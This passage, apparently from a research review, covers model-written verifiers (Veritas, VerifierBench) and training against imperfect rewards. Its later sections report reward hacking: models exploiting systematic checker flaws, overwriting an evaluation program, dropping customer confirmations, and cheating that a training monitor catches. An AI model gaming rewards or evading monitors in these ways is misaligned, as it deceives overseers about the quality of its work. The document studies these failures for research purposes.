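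Suppose the official verifier accepts 40 of 100 candidates, and the generated one accepts 30 of those 40 and none of the other 60. The two verifiers agree on 90% of the candidates, chance agreement is 54%, and κ is 0.78. Unlike discrimination, κ also depends on the share of correct candidates, so values from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

A generated verifier may also crash, or the model may fail to produce one. Zhang and colleagues' main measure, κ*, counts each missing verdict as wrong by replacing it with the opposite of the official verdict. If the verifier in the example returned no verdict on ten of the wrong candidates, its κ* would be 0.58.

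Because official verifiers make mistakes too, the researchers left out the cases where their audit had found faults. This left 58 tasks from τ²-bench, 138 from SWE-bench Verified, 33 from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 39 scientific tasks from TB-Science. All the harnesses in the table used the same model, GLM-5.2.

| Harness | τ²-bench | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench | TB-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
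| Codex CLI | 0.688 | 0.599 | 0.387 | 0.351 |
| OpenCode | 0.563 | 0.678 | 0.336 | 0.474 |
| pi | 0.238 | 0.693 | 0.048 | −0.201 |
| Terminus 2 | 0.185 | 0.518 | −0.043 | 0.165 |
| Hermes | 0.287 | 0.503 | 0.087 | 0.023 |
| Claude Code | 0.726 | 0.557 | 0.238 | 0.144 |
| Gemini CLI | 0.164 | 0.396 | 0.022 | 0.084 |
| Veritas | 0.787 | 0.720 | 0.465 | 0.548 |

Veritas had the highest score on all four benchmarks, but it led the best competitor by between 0.03 and 0.08. Zhang and colleagues ran most configurations once. When they repeated plain Claude Code on τ²-bench, the two runs differed by 0.083, more than Veritas's lead there. The comparison with plain OpenCode is more informative because plain OpenCode is the same agent without the three additions. Veritas scored 0.224 higher than plain OpenCode on τ²-bench, 0.129 higher on Terminal-Bench, 0.074 higher on TB-Science and 0.042 higher on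 SWE-bench Verified.

The two terminal benchmarks are also the fairer test, because Zhang and colleagues added them after they had finished designing Veritas. They had worked with the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in the table while designing it.

Many low scores come from missing verifiers. On Terminal-Bench, pi's verdicts agreed best with the official ones, with a κ of 0.671, but pi gave no verdict on 67 of the 189 candidates. Veritas left only seven without one. When Zhang and colleagues added the same mechanisms to Claude Code, its κ* on Terminal-Bench rose from 0.238 to 0.586, largely because it produced verifiers that had been missing. But the additions slightly lowered Claude Code's score on τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified.

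On two other benchmarks, the verifier only had to choose the better of two responses, and the harness was given both before writing the verifier. Most harnesses did well. Veritas tied for first on one benchmark and judged one fewer pair correctly than the leader on the other.

The researchers also removed one mechanism at a time on τ²-bench:

| Version | κ* on τ²-bench |
|---|---|
| Veritas | 0.787 |
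| Without the evidence header | 0.726 |
| Without the domain rules | 0.472 |
| Without the authoring principles | 0.250 |
| Plain OpenCode, without any of the three | 0.563 |

Without the principles, Veritas did much worse than plain OpenCode. The agent used the extra information to write more checks, and these rejected more correct runs. The header's effect is small enough to be chance on this benchmark, but removing it on SWE-bench Verified raised the number of candidates without a verdict from 15 to 46.

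The result shows that relevant rules help a great deal, but a library for a new company would rarely match its policies as closely as these rules match τ²-bench's. The airline rules come from other τ²-bench tasks, and the banking rules are the titles of τ²-bench's own policy documents. The agent also received the task author's statement of what the task was meant to test.

The τ²-bench scores also provide little evidence of how well the generated verifiers check the confirmation rule. Each task had at most three candidates: an agent's run, the same run without its last change to the database, and an empty run. None was designed to skip a confirmation, and the official checker does not check for one. If an agent skipped confirmation and the official checker accepted the run, a generated verifier would lose points for correctly rejecting it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that κ* penalizes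 verifiers for being correctly stricter than the official ones.

### Other models and rejected solutions

With Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Veritas beat the coding agent of the model's own vendor on all four benchmarks. With GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's Codex CLI did better on the three benchmarks that produced usable results:

| Benchmark | Veritas | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.692 | 0.720 |
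| Terminal-Bench | 0.277 | 0.311 |
| TB-Science | 0.423 | 0.540 |

On τ²-bench, GPT-5.6-sol delivered verifiers for all 11 airline tasks. For the 47 banking tasks, it delivered none in Veritas and two in Codex CLI, so Zhang and colleagues report no banking score. Because these comparisons change the underlying coding agent as well as adding the mechanisms, they do not establish whether the mechanisms hurt GPT-5.6-sol or whether it works better with Codex CLI.

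The most serious weakness appears on Terminal-Bench, where the GLM-5.2 version of Veritas accepted only 15 of 33 reference solutions (45%). At most seven of the other 18 lacked a verdict, so it rejected at least 11 correct solutions. The plain harnesses accepted even fewer reference solutions, between 30% and 42%. This version of Veritas was much better at catching wrong work, rejecting 97% of the candidates with no work done and 89% of the wrong ones made by cutting short or damaging a reference solution.

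This kind of error is hard to overcome with more attempts. The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each correct answer has an independent chance of passing, but the same generated verifier checks every attempt at a task. If it requires a feature that correct solutions lack, it will reject all of them. The solver might therefore never get a solution accepted on some tasks but have no trouble on others.

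Generating a verifier also takes many tokens. On τ²-bench, Veritas used about 1.7 million prompt tokens per task, slightly fewer than plain OpenCode, and over nine tenths of them came from a cache. This much computation is easier to justify when the same verifier will check many attempts, as in training. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their verifiers in a training loop.

### What each method needs in advance

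| Method | What it receives | Where it can be used |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT | A programming problem, many attempts at it and a way to run code | New programming problems that the model usually understands |
| Thought of Search | A description of a kind of puzzle, and feedback from a person or unit tests | New instances of that puzzle |
| AutoPyVerifier | A task description and labeled outputs | New outputs for the same kind of task |
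| Veritas | The task, its initial environment, a list of the evidence and, for some tasks, a library of rules | New tasks in an environment that someone has connected to it |

Veritas can start earliest because it needs no attempts at the task. However, someone has to write an adapter for each new kind of environment. The adapter packages the tasks, specifies the verifier's input, tests whether the verifier runs and collects the result. The same adapter then works for every task in the environment.

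The methods also differ in which unstated requirements they can recover. CodeT can find only requirements that the model's programs and tests tend to agree on. AutoPyVerifier can discover a requirement that nobody has written down, as long as it affects the labels. Veritas can apply a requirement that has never affected a previous attempt, but only if the requirement is in the task, the environment or the library, or follows from them.

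A shop with a written refund policy could add it to the library, and Veritas could then write a checker before the first refund. If the staff had no written policy but could recognize a badly handled refund, they could label a few hundred runs and try AutoPyVerifier. With neither a policy nor labels, a model might still guess that the customer has to confirm, because asking before moving money is common practice, but it could not check whether this shop requires confirmation.

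## How reliable model-written checkers are

On Terminal-Bench, Veritas wrote checkers that accepted fewer than half of the reference solutions. VerifierBench, a benchmark by Yin and colleagues, tests whether other models and harnesses produce checkers with the same weakness. Three of its seven authors also worked on Veritas, so agreement between the two studies isn't independent confirmation.

For each task, an agent receives the instruction and environment that a solver would get, plus a description of the checker's input and output. It has 90 minutes to write a program that accepts or rejects any candidate. The agent never sees the official checker or the candidates later used to test its program. It can invent its own candidates and run a draft of the program on them, which Yin and colleagues call self-testing.

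The 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks and fall into three kinds:

- In 95 tool-call tasks, the checker reads a solver's function calls and decides whether the functions and arguments are right.
- In 80 state tasks, it judges an agent's actions or the changes they make to a database or other environment. The refund would be a task of this kind.
- In 47 code tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it judges a software patch.

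Yin and colleagues ran every finished checker on hidden candidates, 4,993 in all.

| Group | Candidates | Correct? | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 222 | Yes | The designated solution to each task |
| Valid variants | 1,344 | Yes | Cosmetic changes (840) or another way to the same result (504) |
| Ordinary errors | 2,629 | No | Unfinished work, missing steps, wrong values or harmful side effects |
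| Attacks | 798 | No | Attempts to exploit gaps in the checks or to fake success |

### Auditing the labels

A wrong label would penalize a good checker, and official checkers make mistakes too. Yin and colleagues therefore audited the labels and the official checkers in six ways:

1. They ran the official checker on every candidate and compared its verdict with the intended label.
2. They repeated the runs to see whether any verdict changed.
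3. They traced each recorded verdict to the exact version of the candidate and checker that produced it.
4. They looked for candidates that give the checker identical information but carry opposite labels.
5. They confirmed that the candidates would expose three useless checkers, which accept everything, reject everything, or accept only the reference solution.
6. They used mutation testing, which makes a deliberate change to one part of the official checker and tests whether the candidates reveal it.

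Suppose an official refund checker tests the order number, the amount and the credit card, and a mutation deletes the card test. If the modified checker gives every candidate the same verdict as the original did, no candidate fails on the card alone, so the set could not expose a model-written checker that ignores the card. The VerifierBench candidates revealed all 1,410 changes that Yin and colleagues made. However, mutation testing can't reveal a requirement that the official checker never tested, such as the customer's confirmation. A model-written checker that correctly tests for confirmation could therefore lose points for being stricter, as in the Veritas experiments.

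The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of those 37, the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passed. Of the 45 defects, 39 could let wrong work pass. Of the other six, five were answer keys that conflicted with the rules on default arguments, and one was a checker that gave different results on different runs.

### Results by model and task

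The main measure, normalized balanced accuracy, is discrimination times 100. A missing verdict counts as an error whether the candidate is correct or wrong, so a checker that often crashes can score below zero. All 19 models used the same harness, Pi. The table shows seven of these models.

| Model | TPR | TNR | Attacks accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% | 62.1 |
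| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% | 52.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.1% | 80.8% | 12.1% | 48.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 13.2% | 35.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% | 10.6 |

GPT-6-astra had the highest score of the 19 models and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini the lowest. Every model's checkers rejected wrong candidates more reliably than they accepted correct ones. Across models, the true positive rate (TPR) ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%, and the true negative rate (TNR) from 79.2% to 96.3%. Crashes and missing checkers explain only part of this gap, because explicit rejections made up between 57% and 100% of each model's failures to accept a correct candidate. Each model wrote only one checker per task, and the study includes no significance tests, so the order of models with similar scores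 means little.

The kind of task made a large difference. This table gives averages over the 19 models.

| Kind of task | TPR | TNR | Score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 79.2% | 85.8% | 65.0 | GPT-5.6-sol, 85.2 |
| State | 27.7% | 85.2% | 12.9 | Claude Opus 4.8, 34.6 |
| Code | 40.2% | 90.6% | 30.8 | Kimi K3, 76.9 |

On state tasks, every model's checkers accepted fewer than half of the correct candidates. On tool-call tasks, by contrast, eight models' checkers were better at accepting correct candidates than at rejecting wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.8's checkers, for example, accepted 92% of the correct candidates but also 31% of the attacks.

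A checker that accepts few attacks may still be unreliable, because it may also reject correct candidates. On state tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's checkers accepted no attacks but only 23% of the correct candidates.

Yin and colleagues also tried 17 other combinations of model and harness. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 54.0 to 66.2 in Claude Code, the highest score in the study, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 15.0 points in Gemini CLI. Codex lowered the scores of all five models run in it. GPT-5.6-sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2, although in the Veritas experiments it had done better with Codex than with Veritas on three benchmarks. The harnesses also used different reasoning settings, so it is unclear which features caused these changes.

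Raising GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort from low to high barely changed its total score, which rose 0.5 points in Pi and fell 1.3 points in Claude Code. In both harnesses, scores rose on code tasks and fell on state tasks.

One possible reason is the limit of 20 runs in the task environment, which had to cover both exploration and self-testing. In Pi, GPT-6-astra exceeded this limit on 4 of the 127 state and code tasks at low effort and on 77 at high effort. On 30 of the 32 τ²-bench tasks, the high-effort version ran out of runs before writing any of the checker.

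### Checkers that reject every candidate

Most of the wrong rejections came from what Yin and colleagues call all-reject checkers, which rejected every candidate for their task, right or wrong. In detailed records for nine models, these checkers produced 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's wrong rejections. In four further runs with GPT-6-astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 checkers were all-reject.

An average TPR does not show this pattern. In one of those runs, with Pi at low effort, the TPR was 64.0%. The checkers accepted every correct candidate on 123 tasks, some on 23 and none on 76. If a solver made three correct attempts at each task, and each had an independent 64% chance of passing, at least one would pass on 95% of the tasks. But the checkers rejected every correct candidate on 76 of the 222 tasks, so the share of tasks with a passing attempt could not exceed 66%.

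All-reject checkers also raise the TNR, since they reject every wrong candidate. The averages for this run imply that the 147 other checkers accepted about 97% of correct candidates and rejected about 92% of wrong ones, a discrimination of 0.89. These checkers were therefore quite good, and slightly too lenient rather than too strict. But a user with no correct candidate to try can't tell whether the model has written one of these or an all-reject checker.

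The true share of useless checkers may be lower, because the correct candidates for a task are often nearly identical. A single mistaken condition in a checker can then reject all of them, even if the checker would accept a different correct solution.

### Why self-tests missed the errors

Yin and colleagues read the code and logs of selected GPT-6-astra checkers to find out why they had failed. Sixteen of these checkers, covering 12 tasks, imposed a condition the task did not require. Because the researchers chose these cases to explain failures, the numbers don't measure how common each cause is.

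In one banking task, a customer-service agent must submit a customer's application for a credit card and record why the customer is closing an account. GPT-6-astra, working in Claude Code, wrote the checker as follows:

1. To block unrelated changes, it made a list of permitted tools and had the checker reject any other operation.
2. It left out a query that looks up the customer's past disputes. The query appears in the task's public list of tools and changes nothing.
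3. It wrote a self-test with a candidate that was meant to be correct. This candidate didn't use the query either.
4. The checker needed to replay the candidate in the environment, but the model had used up its runs. The self-test therefore returned a rejection.
5. The model acknowledged that it had not finished testing whether a correct candidate would pass, and it submitted the checker anyway.

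All nine correct candidates included the query, and the checker rejected each as an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" without replaying it. A refund checker with this fault would reject an agent for reading the order history before returning the money. More runs would not have revealed the mistake, because only a self-test that included the query could have triggered the faulty condition.

In eight of the 16 cases, as in this one, no candidate that the model considered correct passed a complete self-test. Three of these checkers, for retail tasks, recognized office products with a word list that omitted "headphones". One of them counted two office items in an order that contained three. Each checker rejected all nine correct candidates for its task.

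In the other eight cases, the self-tests passed but used only solutions that the mistaken condition allowed. Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. One task was to fix a bug in Django, a web framework. The checker rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py` to stop patches from interfering with the tests. Django uses that name for ordinary source files, and all four correct candidates changed one of them, so the checker rejected them all.

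The model had tested its checker on a good patch to another file, a bad patch and an empty patch, and the checker gave the right verdict each time. More good patches to that other file would not have exposed the problem. Neither would bad patches, because rejecting them is correct even if the checker does so for the wrong reason.

In Claude Code, the same model wrote a checker for this bug that protected only the test files. That checker accepted all four correct candidates and rejected all ten wrong ones. The faulty checker rejected all 14, so it counts as all-reject, even though it had accepted the good patch in the self-test. The four correct candidates were the same repair with superficial changes, so the faulty checker's four wrong rejections were one mistake counted four times.

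Some failures may be partly due to the instructions. In a task about canceling bookings, the checker received the solver's function calls both as structured data and as raw text. GPT-5.6-sol's checker required the raw text to be valid JSON, so it rejected all seven correct candidates, whose raw text used Python notation. The instructions did not specify a format for the raw text. But the self-test supplied only the structured data, so it never ran the JSON check.

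Running a correct solution can prevent such errors. In a retail task that required exchanging a pair of earbuds, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code carried out the exchange, recorded the resulting state of the environment and built its checker around that record. The checker accepted all nine correct candidates. In Pi, commands failed on the machine, so the model worked out the expected exchange without carrying it out, and its checker rejected all nine. Both checkers rejected all eight wrong candidates.

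Yin and colleagues recommend reserving some runs for the finished checker and testing it on correct solutions that differ in every way the task permits. They have not tested whether this helps.

### Comparison with human-written checkers

Human-written checkers for agent tasks tend to make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong runs. In Zhang and colleagues' audit of τ²-bench's official checkers, the 33 that had accepted some wrong runs caught, on average, only 53% of the runs with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. The audit also included correct runs with a harmless addition, such as an extra query that changes nothing. No official checker rejected any of these, whereas the model-written banking checker did reject this kind of run.

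A likely reason is that people who write a benchmark usually have a reference solution. If their checker rejects it, they can tell the checker is faulty, but they may not notice a missing check until a wrong submission passes. A model writing a checker for a new task has no known-correct solution to test it against, so excessive strictness is as hard to notice as a missing check.

Some human-written checkers are unreliable, such as the SWE-bench tests that reject valid patches. VerifierBench cannot be used to compare human and model error rates directly, because it includes only tasks whose official checkers passed an audit.

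### Independent evidence on generated tests

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found the same strictness in short programming problems. Four Qwen2.5 models wrote tests for the 164 HumanEval problems from the descriptions alone, and the researchers ran these tests on 1,560 correct programs and 904 wrong ones. The tests accepted 19% to 42% of the correct programs and rejected 94% to 98% of the wrong ones, depending on the model. The models did better when they judged the programs directly, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90, compared with 0.31 to 0.59 for their tests.

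Most of the errors were wrong expected outputs. In a separate experiment with the 14-billion-parameter model, 70% of the test suites ran properly but rejected the reference solution because they expected a different result.

Here too, the tests for a problem were usually either good or useless. Test sets that accepted the reference solution rejected at most about 5% of the other correct programs. Discarding the sets that rejected the reference solution would therefore remove most rejections of correct programs, but only 20% to 39% of the sets would remain.

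Chen and colleagues saved many of the discarded tests by running the reference solution on the same inputs and replacing the wrong expected outputs with its results. This raised the usable share from 21% to 69%, and the repaired tests still caught about 95% of the wrong programs. The model had chosen inputs that exposed wrong programs but had miscalculated the correct outputs.

Both remedies need a correct solution, which a new task may not have. A shop could at least record one properly handled refund and discard any checker that rejects it. That would catch many checkers that reject everything, but it would miss a checker that accepts this refund and rejects others handled properly in a different way.

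These Qwen models are old, and they wrote the tests without extended reasoning. Reasoning reduced the F1 gap between judging programs and writing tests from 0.27 to 0.10 for a Claude Opus model, but it did not help GPT-5.1. Models that judge code directly can also invent requirements. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes models rejecting correct programs as inefficient even though the task set no limit on running time.

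Generated tests seem more reliable when they are used only to rank programs. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had models write tests for the same HumanEval problems, then ranked five programs of varying quality for each problem by the share of tests they passed. With ten tests per problem, o3-mini's tests ranked the best program first 88.2% of the time, and GPT-4o's 76.8%. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 25 raised DeepSeek-R1's result from 78.4% to 91.6%.

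This is consistent with the finding of excessive strictness. If two of ten tests expect the wrong output, a correct program passes eight and may still rank first, but a checker that requires all ten will reject it. Ficek and colleagues also found that the tests got worse when the model could see a program that might be wrong, because the models tended to follow whatever program they saw. So showing the model a candidate is a risky way to supply the missing example.

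Generated tests can also be too lenient on harder problems. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 1,840 programming-contest problems, averaging about 37 wrong human submissions each. Three models wrote 50 tests per problem, and a large majority of the tests were invalid when checked against a correct solution. The tests often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong submissions, and they caught every known wrong submission for fewer than 10% of the problems.

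The large number of invalid tests is consistent with the other studies, since an invalid test can reject correct programs. The tests may have missed errors because the problems were harder and because the wrong programs came from a different source. The wrong programs in the Qwen study came from models, and Ma and colleagues found that models' mistakes tend to be more alike than people's. Tests that catch most model errors may therefore miss many human errors.

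*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of checker, one that scans source code for a type of security flaw without running the program. Each of the 300 tasks gives the agent a program before and after a real fix, and the agent's checker should flag only the earlier version. Across 21 combinations of model and harness, 73.7% of attempts produced a checker that distinguished the two versions, but only 32.3% passed the full evaluation. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenCode, reached 45.3%.

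The full evaluation also limits false alarms in the rest of the project and includes a model's ratings of the checker and of how the agent worked, so the lower figure measures more than accuracy. Of 4,360 failed attempts, He and colleagues attributed 16% to too many false alarms, or wrong rejections. The most common cause, at 25%, was running out of time or other resources. CheckerBench therefore supports the finding that models often write unreliable checkers, but it does not show that excessive strictness is the main problem.

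It does agree with VerifierBench that the harness matters, as does running the checker. Kimi K3 succeeded on 38.7% of tasks in the OpenCode harness and 24.3% in Hermes. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro could not see the results of compiling and running its checkers, its success rate fell from 39.7% to 13.3%, though He and colleagues caution that other conditions had also changed between the two runs.

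## Training models against fixed and self-written checkers

When a checker's verdicts serve as rewards, its errors change the model itself. The harm depends largely on whether the model can learn to cause those errors.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a checker errs at random, with the same TPR for every right answer and the same TNR for every wrong one. A right answer then earns an average reward of TPR, and a wrong one earns 1 − TNR. The difference is

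TPR − (1 − TNR) = TPR + TNR − 1,

which is the checker's discrimination, J. Training depends on this difference because the program subtracts the group's average from each reward. If a share q of the attempts is right, the average reward is (1 − TNR) + J·q. After the subtraction, a right answer has an expected J·(1 − q) left and a wrong one has −J·q. Both are J times what a perfect checker would give.

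Gupta and Joshi note that dividing by the group's standard deviation adds a further factor. For example, a checker with a TPR of 0.7 and a TNR of 0.95 has a J of 0.65. If a quarter of the attempts are right, a perfect checker gives right answers an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. In a large group, the imperfect one gives average advantages of about +1.19 and −0.40, or 69% of the perfect checker's values.

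A checker that rejects every answer has a J of 0. About a third of the checkers GPT-6-astra wrote for VerifierBench were like this. Training on such a checker wastes computation and teaches the model nothing, because every answer gets the same reward. A checker that accepts or rejects answers at random also has a J of 0, but its rewards differ within a group, so training changes the model in random directions. If J is negative, training makes the model more likely to give wrong answers.

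Experiments agree with this arithmetic only roughly. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of MATH problems, while correct rewards gave 75.85%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed learning. The type of error also matters. Rad and colleagues trained models to write code with J fixed at 0.3. The final score was 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

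### Errors the model can learn to cause

When a checker accepts wrong answers at random, training rewards different wrong answers each time, so the effects partly cancel out. A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer. If a checker accepts every answer with that feature, training rewards the feature whenever it appears and makes it more common.

Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers to a task, and one of them has the feature and passes the checker. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each. The model becomes more likely to produce the feature, so more of its wrong answers pass, and the checker's TNR falls below the value measured before training.

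Reward hacking can develop without any intention to cheat. If the refund agent is trained against a checker that reads only the database, and some customers never answer when it asks for confirmation, asking lowers its average reward. Training will then tend to make it stop asking.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues built systematic errors into a checker for arithmetic tasks. One error reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, and another held it at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the wrongly rewarded feature appeared in the model's answers at the start of training and on how much extra reward it earned. When the checker accepted the feature only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

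Gupta and Joshi also collect results from verifiers whose weaknesses nobody had planted:

| Source of the reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Judge that returns only "yes" or "no" | 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed |
| Step verifier used to reward whole answers | Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16% |
| Evaluation program that the model could overwrite | Phi-4-mini cheated in 99.9% of attempts, and its accuracy ended at 1.2% |
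| Answer checker that wrongly rejected some right answers | Accuracy ended at 51.82%, compared with 54.46% after repair of the verdicts |

The wrong rejections in the last row did far less damage than the errors in the other rows, but the studies used different models and tasks.

### A preregistered study of leaky tests

Hand-written tests often accept some wrong programs, and they accept the same ones every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) studied how such tests affect training. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

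The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. In one condition, a program earned a reward by passing the problem's original tests (about three per problem). In the other, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests. Everything else was the same: 250 training problems, 400 training steps, five random seeds and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The final scores came from running the larger test sets on problems held out of training.

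The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the model trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on the held-out problems than the model trained on the larger test sets. The upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance. If anything, the comparison favored the larger test sets, because they supplied the training reward in one condition and the final score in both.

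The wrong programs that earned rewards did not become more common during training. Their share was near its long-run level from the first steps, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. One likely reason the models did not learn to make more of these mistakes is that each gap in the tests let through particular wrong programs for one problem, so exploiting it would not have helped with the next. By contrast, the features in Egashira and colleagues' experiment earned a reward on many tasks.

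Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger test sets and found that about 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others may have failed because of quirks in the extra tests, so comparing two test suites can exaggerate how often the weaker one accepts wrong programs. Repeating the study with two other small models gave 45% and 63%.

A small audit before training predicted which problems would produce the most wrong reward. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of wrong reward later given for each problem. The audit requires a stricter set of tests, which a new task usually lacks. The reassuring result on held-out problems also comes only from short training runs on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger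 model might find gaps in the tests that these models could not.

### A rising reward with falling quality

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found clear damage in a setting where they could calculate the true quality of every attempt. In this setting, a set of rules decides whether an agent may take an action, based on ten features such as the tool, the agent's role and the action's target. The model has to state the decision and cite the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every smallest set of features that settles a decision.

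The true score is mainly an F1 score, the harmonic mean of P, the share of cited features that matter, and R, the share of necessary features that the explanation cites. One weaker verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. If three features settle it and an explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, P is 3/8 and R is 1. The true score is then 0.55, but the weaker verifier gives the explanation full marks.

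Each training run lasted 150 steps and began with a model whose true score was 0.731.

| What the reward measured | Reward at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Whether the cited features were enough | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| The share of necessary features cited | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Only whether the decision was right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The first row averages two runs. In the next two rows, the model learned to cite more features than it needed. Judged by reward alone, these runs would have looked more successful than training on the true score.

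Rewarding only the decision failed for another reason. The model almost always got the decision right, so in 137 of the 150 steps, every attempt in a group earned the same reward and the model learned nothing.

One imperfect verifier, a language model used as the judge, left the true score about as high as exact checking did. The verifier that checked only whether the cited features were enough reduced the true score in all ten replication runs, by varying amounts, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The study covers one narrow task and models of about 4 billion parameters.

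### Learning only from rejections

Many partial checks are trustworthy when they reject an answer but not when they accept one. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes three tests may still have a bug. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this imbalance with Qwen3-4B in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. On three coding benchmarks, between 21% and 65% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong. When the model checked its own answers to olympiad math problems for errors, 96% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but so were 46% of those it accepted.

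Their method, NOPO, makes rejected answers less probable and does not directly reward accepted ones. For each rejected answer y to a problem x, the loss is

(c/G)·(2/β)·log(1 + exp(β·Δ)), where Δ = log P(y | x) − log P_ref(y | x).

Here G is the number of attempts in the group and c is the number that passed. P and P_ref are the probabilities that the current model and a fixed reference model assign to the answer, and β sets how sharply the pressure changes. The pressure fades once the answer is much less probable under the current model than under the reference model. The factor c/G reduces the pressure when few attempts pass, because a model that only learns what to avoid may move toward other wrong answers.

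Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B originally solved 46.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. Ordinary training with the same checks raised this to 48.9%, and NOPO raised it to 52.9%. These figures do not measure how often a single answer would be right.

A checker that rejects every answer would have no effect on training with NOPO, because c would be 0. But many model-written checkers reject only some answers, and too many of those are correct, especially on tasks like the refund, where the checkers in VerifierBench rejected most of the correct work. If such a checker accepted some good answers and rejected others over a harmless difference, NOPO would train the model to avoid the rejected ones.

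### Four verifiers from the Qwen team

Software companies train models on many kinds of work, so they need more than one kind of reward. *The Verification Horizon* judges rewards by three criteria:

- Scalability is whether the verifier can produce enough verdicts for training at a reasonable cost.
- Faithfulness is how much of what the user wants the verifier measures.
- Robustness is whether its verdicts remain reliable for unusual answers and as the model gets better at exploiting mistakes.

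The Qwen team argues that most methods meet only two of these. Tests are cheap and fairly robust but measure a small part of what users want. A language model can judge more of it cheaply but is easier to exploit. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them. The team studied four verifiers:

| Verifier | Kind of work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Repairs to existing software | Good tests are hard to match to an unclear request |
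| Rubric judge | Websites | Code and screenshots do not show how a page responds to a visitor |
| Reactions of users | Daily work with a coding assistant | Users seldom say that something was good |
| Agent that inspects finished code | Long software projects | The description leaves many details open |

For websites, a judge that saw only code and screenshots rewarded longer code, so the model learned to write more of it. The judge then also received a record of a program using each page in a browser, for example by clicking buttons and filling in forms. Training with this judge gave better test scores without the growth in length. An intermediate Qwen model improved from 78 to 84 in a human evaluation after training on the best of four attempts, as chosen by this judge.

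The rubric judge also shows that a verifier can suit one use better than another. It ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Averaging over hundreds of tasks can rank models well even if individual verdicts are poor, but training uses the individual verdicts.

The user reactions came from 125,528 records of software engineers working with an assistant. A model classified each reply after the initial request as positive, negative or neutral. Only 3.5% were positive, since people usually go on to the next request when the work is good, and 20.0% were negative. Training on these reactions improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 points on one. For long projects, training on data the inspecting agent selected worked better than training on the same amount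 of randomly chosen data.

The largest experiment concerned software repairs. A quality filter removed tasks whose instructions were unclear or whose tests did not match the instructions. A monitor examined the agent's whole run for signs of cheating, such as looking up the published fix, and reduced the reward if it found suspicious behavior. After each stretch of training, another agent reviewed recent runs and added new kinds of cheating to the monitor's list.

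The table divides the runs that passed the tests into clean ones and "hacked" ones, which triggered the monitor.

| Benchmark | Clean, no monitor | Hacked, no monitor | Clean, with monitor | Hacked, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% | 41.35% | 64.98% | 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% | 23.76% | 66.33% | 0.84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% | 20.61% | 50.27% | 0.13% |
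| Average | 40.22% | 28.57% | 60.53% | 0.56% |

*The Verification Horizon* attributes the change in the averages to the filter and the monitor together, but the conditions compared in the table differ only in the monitor. With monitoring, the total share of runs that passed the tests, whether clean or hacked, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so someone relying on the tests alone would have concluded that monitoring made the model worse.

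The same monitor supplied part of the reward and counted the hacked runs, so the count can fall either because the model hacks less or because it hacks in ways the monitor misses. The rise in clean passes suggests that much of the improvement is real, but confirming this would require a monitor that was not used in training.

### Whether every fixed reward fails

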